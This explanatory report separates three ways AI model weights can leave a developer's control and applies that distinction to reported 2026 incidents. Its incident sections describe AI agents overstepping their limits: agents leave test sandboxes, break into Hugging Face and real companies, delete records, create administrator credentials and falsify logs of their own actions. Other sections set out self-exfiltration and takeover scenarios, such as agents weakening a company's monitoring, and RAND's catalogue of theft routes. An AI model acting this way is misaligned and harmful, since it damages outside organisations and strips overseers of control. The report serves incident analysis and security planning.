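# Theft, accidental release and self-exfiltration of AI models: how to tell the three risks apart

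## Three ways a model can leave its developer's control

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train the model, a developer uses software that runs text and other data through it and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. To run the trained model, a computer uses the weights to calculate an answer to an input, such as a user's question. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can therefore run the model, with or without the developer's agreement.

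Some developers release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet. A closed-weight model can leave its developer's control in three ways: a person can steal the weights, someone can release them by mistake, or the model can copy them out itself. Reports, company policies and laws often treat these as a single risk, although they leave different evidence and mostly call for different precautions.

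### What the weights are worth and where they sit

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, compares the cost of making a model with the cost of running a stolen one. Making a model takes chips, training data and engineering knowledge. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the arrangement of parts that the weights fit into. A skilled person might infer the architecture from the weights file. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). At that rate, GPT-4's training cost would buy more than fifteen trillion tokens. Both models are old now, but the gap between training and running costs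 makes weights worth stealing. The thief can also use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

Copies of a model's weights are kept in several places. During training, the weights are on a cluster of linked chips, and the developer saves snapshots of them, called checkpoints. Finished versions go into storage, often a model registry from which staff and automated systems fetch them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a worked example of model theft in which an insider accesses the registry. To answer customers, the developer loads further copies onto inference servers, the machines that run the model. Developers rent much of their hardware, so some copies are in data centres owned by a cloud company or another partner.

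RAND pointed out that commercial models have to stay online. This limits how far a developer can isolate them. Size helps the defender, since the weights of a leading model run to terabytes and a text answer is tiny by comparison. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists this among the defender's advantages, and the enormous number of daily calls to the model as the attacker's main one. An attacker can hide stolen data among the answers to those calls.

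A developer can lose track of copies of its models even when it has full authority to search the systems that hold them. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI had locked down the weights of a family of internal research models by 23 July, according to its technical report. Its staff later found another checkpoint, which was little used, and the company shut it down on 29 July.

Outside the company, nobody has that authority. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over a hundred experts, describes what happens after a developer publishes weights. Hosting sites can take the file down, which puts off casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it, pass it on or upload it elsewhere, and the developer cannot make them install a safety fix. This part of the report is about deliberate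 releases, but a file that got out some other way is no easier to recall.

### Theft, accidental release and self-exfiltration

Theft means that a person or organisation deliberately obtains a model's weights without permission. For example, an engineer might take money from a foreign company to copy a checkpoint to a private storage account. The engineer is an insider, someone with legitimate access to the developer's systems. A hacker who breaks in from outside and takes the same checkpoint also commits theft.

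In an accidental release, an error makes a model's weights available to people who should not have them. For example, a contractor preparing a trial for a customer might put the weights in an online folder and mistakenly make the folder public. Strangers could then find the link and download the weights before anyone notices.

Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control, without authorisation or instruction from any human. To do this, the model must be working as an agent, with tools and the ability to run commands. Suppose a developer assigns an agent to speed up a slow storage system. While working, the agent finds a password for the registry and another for a rented server abroad, and it copies its own weights from the registry to that server without anyone asking it to.

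| | Theft | Accidental release | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A person or organisation, outside the developer or inside it | Someone who makes a mistake while handling the weights | The model, running as an agent |
| Does anyone intend it? | Yes, the thief | No | No human does |
| Who holds the copy afterwards | The thief, and anyone the thief passes it to | Whoever found it, possibly a great many people | Whoever owns the receiving computers, perhaps without knowing it |
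| What harm people fear | A rival, criminal group or state uses the model without its safeguards | The same misuse, by anyone who cares to try | A model runs with nobody able to stop it |

Intention is hard to apply to self-exfiltration because whether a model can intend anything is a philosophical question. A person classifying an incident doesn't need to settle it and only needs to establish that no human wanted or ordered the copy. It also matters who holds the copy. A thief can switch a stolen model off, and a government can arrest, sanction or negotiate with the thief. After a self-exfiltration, there may be nobody who can switch the model off or whom a government can deal with.

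Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, falls outside all three. It copies abilities and leaves the weights where they are.

### Why people merge them

All three risks involve the same file, the model's weights, and a developer who finds them on an unknown server sees much the same thing however they got there. The usual technical term, exfiltration, adds to the confusion. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from an open-source security body, takes its definition from the American standards agency NIST: the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". This definition does not specify who transfers the information or what the information is.

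"Exfiltration" can describe the removal of weights or other data, by a person or a model. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, the exfiltrator is an adversary who has taken over the inference server and works with an outside party. This could be a human spy or a misbehaving model with an accomplice. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and one agent posted a message about preparing an "exfil". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this referred to a dataset connected with the test the agents were taking. The word was correct even though it did not refer to weights.

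The word "escape" is used even more loosely. *AISN #78*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), covered the incident and similar ones at Anthropic under the headline "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". The story is about models that got out of internal tests and hacked companies, but someone who saw only the headline could easily conclude that the models' weights were now outside the developers' control.

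Theft and accidental release are also easy to confuse. RAND wrote that a leading model had "irreversibly leaked" at least once, arguably twice, and referred to press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Bengio and colleagues, writing two years later, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true only if a leak is different from a theft. Yet Bengio and colleagues also use the phrase "theft or leakage", grouping the two as most people do, and a reader who treats them as synonyms will get the historical record wrong.

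### Where the distinction comes from

The clearest early statement on self-exfiltration is a blog post by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, titled *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023). Leike was responding to a wave of new tests for worrying abilities in models, including persuasion, hacking and help with biological weapons. He thought the most important question for the risk of misalignment, where a model does not follow its developer's intent, was whether the model could copy its own weights to a server that its owner does not control.

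On Leike's account, you control a model as long as you are able to shut it off, limit who can use it, relocate it or delete it. Such a model may still do damage, but once you notice, you can stop it and limit further damage. If the model runs on someone else's server, you have to ask the owner for help. The owner may be slow or hostile, and the model may be copied again in the meantime. Leike's rule of thumb for the near future is whether the model is running on your servers. Taken literally, this gives the wrong answer for a developer that rents its servers, because the developer doesn't own them but can still delete what is on them. The fuller test of whether you can actually take the model down handles that case better.

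Leike distinguished self-exfiltration from attacks that come from outside the laboratory. Leike's post said that nobody had ever seen a digital system hack itself, except for self-modifying viruses, which are simple programs by comparison. It added that self-exfiltration is mainly a danger with proprietary models, because open models are "already exfiltrated with their release". RAND later wrote that there is likewise no value in guarding particular copies of a model against theft once the model is public. All three risks therefore apply to closed-weight models, and to open-weight models only before their release.

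Leike named three ways a model could escape. It could persuade an employee to take the weights out, trick an employee into doing so, or exploit a security hole in the systems it runs on. The first two involve an employee, and the records of such a copy might look just like those of an insider theft. Leike concluded that developers should test whether a model can persuade real laboratory engineers and find bugs in the software that guards the real servers, and should judge the results against their current security. The more employees have direct access to the weights, the easier the model's task. Some much-discussed abilities, such as weapons design and machine-learning research, matter little for escape, though they affect how much harm follows. A model's ability to survive and copy itself outside the developer's systems matters only after the weights have left.

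Leike was explicit that a model able to self-exfiltrate is not necessarily inclined to do so. But once a model has that ability, its developer has to show that it is aligned well enough not to make a serious attempt.

Leike expected an escaped model to cause chaos and harm, though not necessarily catastrophe. It would probably fall behind newer models, since building a better successor takes a great many chips and world-class skill. It might find a niche, perhaps a criminal one, that earned enough to pay for its cloud computing. Bad actors might also steal it, in which case a self-exfiltration would become a theft. Tighter security stops weaker models, so any model that does get past it will be more capable and more harmful.

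Leike's usage is broader than the definition given above in that it includes cases where a person, inside or outside the laboratory, instructs the model to copy itself out. Such cases are better classed as theft, because a human wanted the weights and used the model to get them. The distinction hardly matters for testing, since the model needs the same skills in both cases, but it matters a good deal to an investigator who has to work out whether a person is behind the copy.

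RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights by malicious actors. It catalogues attack routes, grades attackers by their resources, up to nation-states, and sets out five security levels to match. Bengio and colleagues discuss stolen and leaked weights in their chapter on open-weight models, because they reason that a stolen closed model poses much the same risks as an open one, possibly with none of the mitigations. They discuss a model's ability to copy itself in a different chapter, on loss of control.

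### Loss of control without moving the weights

Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Theft alone does not qualify, because the thief controls the stolen model. Loss of control also does not require a copy. Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant capabilities, and autonomous replication is only one of them. A model can use others, such as deception and evading oversight, without being copied or moved.

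The July 2026 incident is a milder example. OpenAI was running tests in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to contain a program's actions. Its agents got out onto the internet and, by OpenAI's account, took "dangerous actions that no human directed", including the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI was still able to shut the models down, so the case does not meet Bengio and colleagues' standard. The agents harmed an outside company through the commands they ran, which did not require them to take their weights with them.

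Some observers still wanted to know whether the weights had also left. *But have the weights left the server* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that no copy of the model was running elsewhere, even if that seemed unlikely. Several commenters thought it very unlikely, because the machine where an agent runs commands is almost certainly separate from the inference server that holds the weights. One admitted to guessing about OpenAI's set-up. Another objected that the agents had already moved from machine to machine inside the company.

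The same discussion raised the possibility that an agent's harness could leave without the model's weights. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the comparatively small program that repeatedly calls the model and carries out its commands. With stolen credentials, or stolen money to pay for access, the harness could keep calling the model while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. Leike's rule of thumb would then give the wrong answer, at least until the developer found and closed the account.

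In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators of the incident, described a scenario that goes much further but also doesn't require the weights to leave the developer. Cotra expected that within about six months, agents would be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company. Such agents could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As staff handed over more of their work, the agents could end up running the company and the development of its future systems.

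## Classifying an incident: what left, who acted and who holds it now

In the scenario Cotra described, the weights stay put and the harm comes from what the agents do. In an ordinary theft, the weights leave and the model does nothing. An investigator can sort most incidents, including these two, by asking five questions in order:

1. What left?
2. Who started it?
3. Did someone entitled to authorise the step do so?
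4. Did a human instruct the model to take it?
5. Who controls any copy now?

### What each answer rules out

The weights may have left, or someone may have copied only the model's abilities by distillation. Other incidents involve research know-how, such as the recipe for a training run, or credentials, meaning passwords and digital keys. Sometimes only an agent's commands leave, and they do damage on other people's computers. If the weights stayed where they were, the incident was not a theft, an accidental release or a self-exfiltration as defined above. Know-how saves a rival time, but the rival still has to pay for the training. Stolen credentials may open the storage that holds the weights, so the classification is provisional until someone has checked what they opened. Investigators who find no sign that the weights left can conclude that they stayed only if the records are complete.

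Investigators can find out who started an incident by tracing it back to the earliest deliberate step or mistake. If a person set out to get the weights, the event was not simply an accidental release. If it started with a mistake, such as somebody wrongly making a folder public, no thief was involved at that point, although one may appear later. If it started with an agent's action, self-exfiltration is possible, but the agent may also have been following a person's orders or making a mistake in a legitimate task.

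Authorisation has to cover the particular step. A developer that deliberately publishes its weights has made an open release, which is none of the three risks. A working password or an open network connection gives an agent access, but not permission. Permission has to come from a person entitled to give it, so one agent cannot grant it to another.

If a human told the model to copy its weights out, the event was not self-exfiltration. It was theft if that person had no right to give the order. Here too, the instruction has to cover the copying itself. Almost every agent is working on a task that a person set, so if any task counted as an instruction, almost no model could self-exfiltrate. A human can also direct a model to commit crimes without taking its weights. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. Anthropic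 treated the campaign as misuse of its model by malicious people, although "AI-orchestrated" might suggest that the model acted on its own.

Who controls a copy rarely changes the incident's category, but it determines whether anyone can still delete the copy and whom the developer has to approach about it. Control can change within hours, so any record of who has it needs a date.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

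In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking, so that it could measure their full ability. It kept them in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but from 8 July agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and ran commands on dozens of its servers. On 19 July agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. An alert that day set off an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI's staff connected the activity with a break-in that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

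OpenAI then invited METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, to investigate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) put the number of agents involved far higher than early news reports had. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a makeshift message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

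Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first notice, on 21 July, that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly hoped to find clues there about how the test was scored. Agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers within hours of setting up the board, but they had inferred from the published paper about the test that the scoring would also check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

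METR's interpretation is better supported than a notice written in the first days, because it is based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the models' written reasoning. OpenAI also later agreed that many agents kept attacking when they already had the right answer. But METR's staff could not read that much text themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warned that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

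A model would not need to copy its own weights to act on either motive. This is only weak evidence that no model did so, because some agents went on to collect access and credentials for the group's general use.

#### Whether any weights moved

By OpenAI's account, the agents took four private code repositories from Hugging Face, many credentials, rows from private datasets and files connected with cybersecurity tests. OpenAI didn't mention any weights among them, but it never stated outright that none of its own weights had left.

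METR's investigation cannot fill the gap, because its remit excluded the extent of the security breach and everything after 13 July. It therefore missed 19 July, when the agents' access to OpenAI's systems was greatest. That day they read 956 stored secrets, including keys to other internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, on the same day, a different internal model found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself.

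Size is the best argument that the weights stayed. The largest file for which OpenAI gave a size was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a leading model's weights. A reader of *But have the weights left the server* added that anyone whose computers had enough memory to run such a model would probably notice. These are good reasons to think that no weights moved, but they don't verify it. A careful record would read "no evidence that weights left; not independently verified". For independent verification, OpenAI would have to let outsiders examine who read the storage that held the weights in July and how much data left those machines.

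Hugging Face also stores other people's models. According to The Record, the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. This is reassuring to people who use those models, but the finding does not cover copying or any private models. Copying is less of a concern for public models because anyone can already download them.

#### The other four questions

The agents started the incident, and METR traced the main message board to a single agent that was asking for help with an impossible task. OpenAI had authorised the agents to attack only the test's target software, and they often recognised this limit in their written reasoning. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the board, called the attack unethical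 and refused to join.

No human instructed the agents to do any of this. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and the assignments they received beyond that, sometimes hundreds of them, came from other agents. As far as the evidence goes, this rules out theft by someone using a model as a tool.

OpenAI still holds the research model's weights and has since encrypted them and restricted access. The data from Hugging Face is more scattered. Agents had put some of it in public datasets and used a stranger's account on another service for storage. OpenAI arranged for the public files in that account to be removed, but anyone who downloaded them before then may still have copies.

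On this evidence, the July incident was an unauthorised intrusion by agents, not the theft, accidental release or self-exfiltration of a model. OpenAI said such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident.

#### How the news described it

*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) said that the agent "freed itself from confinement". *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* (ndurner) collected similar headlines, including one from the Austrian broadcaster ORF in which an AI "breaks out", and objected to them. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, also objected: "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). *The Hugging Face Incident* (Astral Codex Ten) argued instead that people who played the event down as anything other than a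 misaligned AI going rogue were missing the point.

Woodward was speaking in July, before METR had published the agents' instructions. Someone had asked the agents to hack, but only one target and through one weakness, so his remark is true of the assigned task but not of the attack on Hugging Face. The argument over "rogue" is about authorisation and instruction, and settling it either way would reveal nothing about the weights. The phrase "breaks out" is as ambiguous as "escape".

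### Anthropic's four test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

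In each case the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to its prompt, it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in the environment, which an outside partner had built, gave it access to the internet.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public site where programmers download Python code. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several outside accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real. The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after trying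 and failing to abort its task.

Anthropic's account describes no movement of weights in any of the four incidents. The model sent out commands and, in some cases, got back other people's data and credentials. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. That makes an undetected copy of the weights less likely than in OpenAI's case, where agents had spent days learning to falsify the records of their actions. Still, searching transcripts for break-ins is not the same as checking where the weights went.

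Authorisation is less clear here than in the OpenAI case, because none of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 treated a real company as part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched. But permission to attack an invented company does not cover a real one, and nobody at Anthropic could have given permission on the real company's behalf. No human instructed the models to attack real systems.

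At first Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that everything was simulated, and the company accepted this. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers reran the models from particular points in the transcripts with altered evidence. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that it might do harm but usually attacked anyway. It held back only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded much better, going ahead far less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

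A model has also misbehaved without a configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

News reports described Anthropic's models in the same way as OpenAI's. TechSpot wrote that they "went rogue and hacked three organizations". The hacking claim is accurate, but "rogue" fits Mythos 5 better than the research model, which stopped. When Anthropic re-ran the research model's case, however, the model usually kept going.

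### Mixed cases

Some incidents involve both a human and a model, or both a mistake and a crime. The five questions still work if the investigator answers them separately for each step.

Suppose an outsider hides instructions in a web page, and a developer's agent reads the page and sends files to the outsider's server. The agent copied the files, but it did so on a human's instructions, so this was not self-exfiltration. If the files were weights, the outsider stole the model. If they were customer records, the incident was data theft, not model theft. If the outsider asked for only one document and the agent, unprompted, also sent its own weights, the record needs two entries, theft for the document and self-exfiltration for the weights. The outsider now holds both, so the category cannot be determined from the holder alone.

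If an employee tells a model to copy itself to a private account, the incident is insider theft, even though the model does the copying. The employee's login and instruction are genuine, but they don't make the copy authorised. If the employee had instead told an agent to make a routine backup and the agent had picked a public folder by mistake, the incident would be an accidental release, because nobody wanted the weights to get out.

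A model can also act through a person, as in Leike's example of a model that persuades an employee to carry the weights out. This is self-exfiltration because the model started it without human instruction. If the employee knew what was in the file, it is also theft. An investigator who checks only the login records will find the employee but may miss the model's part, so the employee's conversations with the model are also evidence.

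A thief may also find weights that somebody exposed by mistake. The exposure is an accidental release from the moment strangers can reach the file, whether or not anyone takes it. If someone finds the file, realises that it is confidential and copies it, that person has also committed a theft. Even after the thief is caught, the developer still has to find out who else downloaded the file, because anyone could have reached it while it was exposed.

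### Recording the cause and the enabling condition

Anthropic's July account listed a configuration error in place of the cause. This is an easy mistake to make because the error is usually simpler to find than the cause and much simpler to fix. The remedy is to record the error and the cause separately.

The cause is the act or mistake that moved the weights or did the harm, and the entry should name who or what committed it. An enabling condition is a weakness that let the act succeed but would have done no harm if no human or model had taken advantage of it. An open internet connection in a test is an enabling condition. A public folder of weights is the cause of an accidental release, because the exposure is itself the harm, and it becomes an enabling condition of any theft that follows.

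An incident's category should depend only on its cause, but repairs should address both the isolation failure and the model's behavior. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that Claude should behave properly even when isolation fails. If a developer only closes the connection, it still has a reckless model that will sooner or later encounter another gap, while retraining the model alone leaves the original gap open to a human attacker.

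| Case | Cause | Enabling condition | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Agents attacked outside systems to learn how a test was scored | Flaws in a shared service; exposed credentials; no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Agent intrusion; no evidence that weights left |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Models recklessly attacked real systems | Internet left open by mistake; prompts that set no scope | Agent intrusion; no movement of weights described |
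| Outsider's hidden instructions obtain the weights | The outsider's instructions | An agent that obeys text from strangers and can read the weights | Theft |
| Employee orders the model to copy itself to a private account | The employee's order | One person can move weights without a second approval | Theft by an insider |
| Thief copies weights from a public folder | The thief's copying | The folder made public by mistake | Theft, plus a separate entry for the accidental release |

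An entry for the cause may also need to explain why the model acted as it did, which is usually the least certain part. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, for the most serious ones, to investigate what drove the model and how training and deployment produced it. OpenAI has begun to do this for the July incident. It found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating and for probing its surroundings, which may have made the later behaviour more likely. Anthropic looked for a root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but did not find a definite one.

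Noting who established each fact also helps. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* separates what the models did, what the system around them permitted and what Hugging Face had confirmed. METR independently examined the agents' conduct up to 13 July, but the account of the events of 19 July comes from OpenAI. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check on whether its weights stayed where they were.

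## Estimating the risk of theft

Theft of a model may never happen, or may already have happened without anyone noticing. An assessor can estimate the risk in five steps: name the attacker, rate its capacity, list the routes open to it, compare them with the developer's defences, and ask what the attacker could do with the weights. RAND's 2024 report provides a method for the first four steps. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and specialists in government.

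### The attacker and its capacity

RAND divides attacks into five classes, which it calls operational capacity (OC) categories, according to the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | A hobbyist | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional hacker working alone | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
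| OC3 | A criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, for several months (an insider has far less, but starts with access) | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | A leading state-sponsored group | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | A leading state, on one of its top priorities | 1,000 specialists, for years | Up to $1 billion |

The OC classes describe operations, and one organisation can run operations of several classes. RAND estimated that the most capable states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A strong hacking group counts as OC2 when it attacks targets of opportunity. An assessor who identifies a foreign state as the attacker therefore also has to judge how badly that state wants these particular weights.

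RAND's OC3 category groups insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, but the precautions only partly overlap. A developer that has prepared for one may still be vulnerable to the other.

RAND also warned against rating an attacker by the price of an attack. A new way of breaking into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it again for much less.

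### The routes

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking, such as running unauthorised code or using stolen passwords. The other five are attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and other ways into isolated networks; physical break-ins; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a spy among job applicants. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations.

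For each route, RAND scored each class of attacker's chance of success from 1 to 5. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, from up to 20 per cent for a 1 to more than 80 per cent for a 5.

One route is to find a less secure copy of the data instead of attacking the well-guarded original. A developer can overlook such a copy, as OpenAI did with a little-used checkpoint that its staff found only after they had locked down the rest of the model family. RAND gave both the amateur and the lone professional a 2 for this route, or a 20 to 40 per cent chance. Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) got a 3, or 40 to 60 per cent, and both classes of state operation got a 5. The lone professional scores no higher than the amateur despite having ten times the budget, and the largest jump is between criminals and states. For bribery, the same five classes score 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. The largest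 jump there comes at OC3, so a developer worried about bribery has to think about criminals almost as much as about states.

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if other obstacles remained, so a score of 5 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of losing the model. Multiplying the percentages along a chain of attacks doesn't give the chance of theft either, because each one already accounts for the attacker's ability to complete any earlier steps.

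Each score also covers only a single operation. If ten attackers each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. Real attempts on one company are not independent, since a defence that stops one will often stop others, but the combined risk is still higher than the risk from any one attempt.

RAND's scores put an amateur's chance of success above 20 per cent on only 10 of the 38 routes. They put a top-priority state operation's chance above 20 per cent on all 38, and above 80 per cent on 20 of them. These state scores are the least certain, because the experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers. Most of the experts also commented on only a minority of routes.

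### The defences

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes of attacker. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND's wording is weaker for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND generally assigned each precaution to the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the route it blocks. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for the two weakest classes of attacker and 4 for the third, so precautions against bribery belong at SL3. RAND then adjusted the results with its experts, partly to make sure that a second defence would remain if the first failed.

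A developer at SL3 has no good reason to expect to stop an OC4 operation, though it might succeed. A developer at SL4, the matching level, has grounds for confidence but no guarantee. RAND said its lists of precautions were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Strong protection against one category of attack also does not protect against the other eight.

The scores could be too high or too low for a particular company. They assume an average technology firm with basic security, at about SL1, so they overstate the danger to a developer with stronger security. But they cover only routes that the experts knew about in 2024, and they mostly assume that a state attacker is foreign. Protecting the weights is much harder if the developer's own government might use its domestic powers to take them.

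### What the attacker could do with the weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that someone who holds a model's weights has an "immediate, deployable capability". A thief can run the model or train it further without doing any research. The harm depends on the thief's computing power. A criminal group could rent enough to run a stolen model for fraud or hacking. A state could run many copies and use some of them to speed up its own AI research. A hobbyist might be unable to run the model at all, but could still sell the file or post it online, and then the harm would no longer depend on the original thief's computing power.

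Suppose a developer at SL3 has an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The developer's defences are roughly equal to a criminal syndicate's efforts but one level too weak for a routine state operation. A state also has more use for the model than a syndicate does, and more computing power to run it. The main theft risk therefore comes from states, even though criminals are far more numerous. If the model were only slightly better than one that anybody can download, most criminals would have little reason to steal it.

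### The public record

RAND counted one or two leaks of leading models. But as of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public theft of weights, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. There have been thefts and intrusions involving other things AI companies want to protect.

The best-known criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom the US Justice Department charged in March 2024. According to the indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's confidential files into a notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He did this for about a year while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands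 of them into a supercomputer. They did not contain model weights, and copying terabytes of data this way would be far more conspicuous than copying PDFs. But the case shows that an insider at a company with a large security budget could copy secrets for months.

#### Distillation

American officials have made much broader accusations about distillation. Just Security reports Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The most detailed official account is a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024,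 probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

According to the agencies, the companies sent their questions through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers. They also used a grey market of proxy services, known as "transfer stations", to hide where the requests came from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of programmers. They spread the traffic across many services so that no single provider would see all of it.

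News coverage described this as stealing, for example in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) and, about an earlier White House memo, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The companies may well have broken the developers' terms of use, but they received only answers, which the service is meant to provide, and did not obtain any weights this way. A developer could keep its weights secure and still have its model's abilities copied through distillation. It can cut off the supply of answers by closing the accounts, whereas a thief who has the weights needs nothing more from the developer.

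Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. Scale is good evidence of effort, but it doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from the distilled models' answers.

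RAND's 38 routes include distillation because its study covered mimicking a model as well as stealing one. RAND gave distillation a score of only 3, even for a top-priority state operation. That score looks low if six companies have been distilling models on an industrial scale, although copying some of a model's abilities is easier than reproducing the whole model. RAND did mark distillation as a route that might change very quickly.

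#### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, writes that they got in through third-party software. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The agents then got in through commercial tools that Anthropic and many other companies use for administration and sales, and reached meeting records, salary details and internal chat messages.

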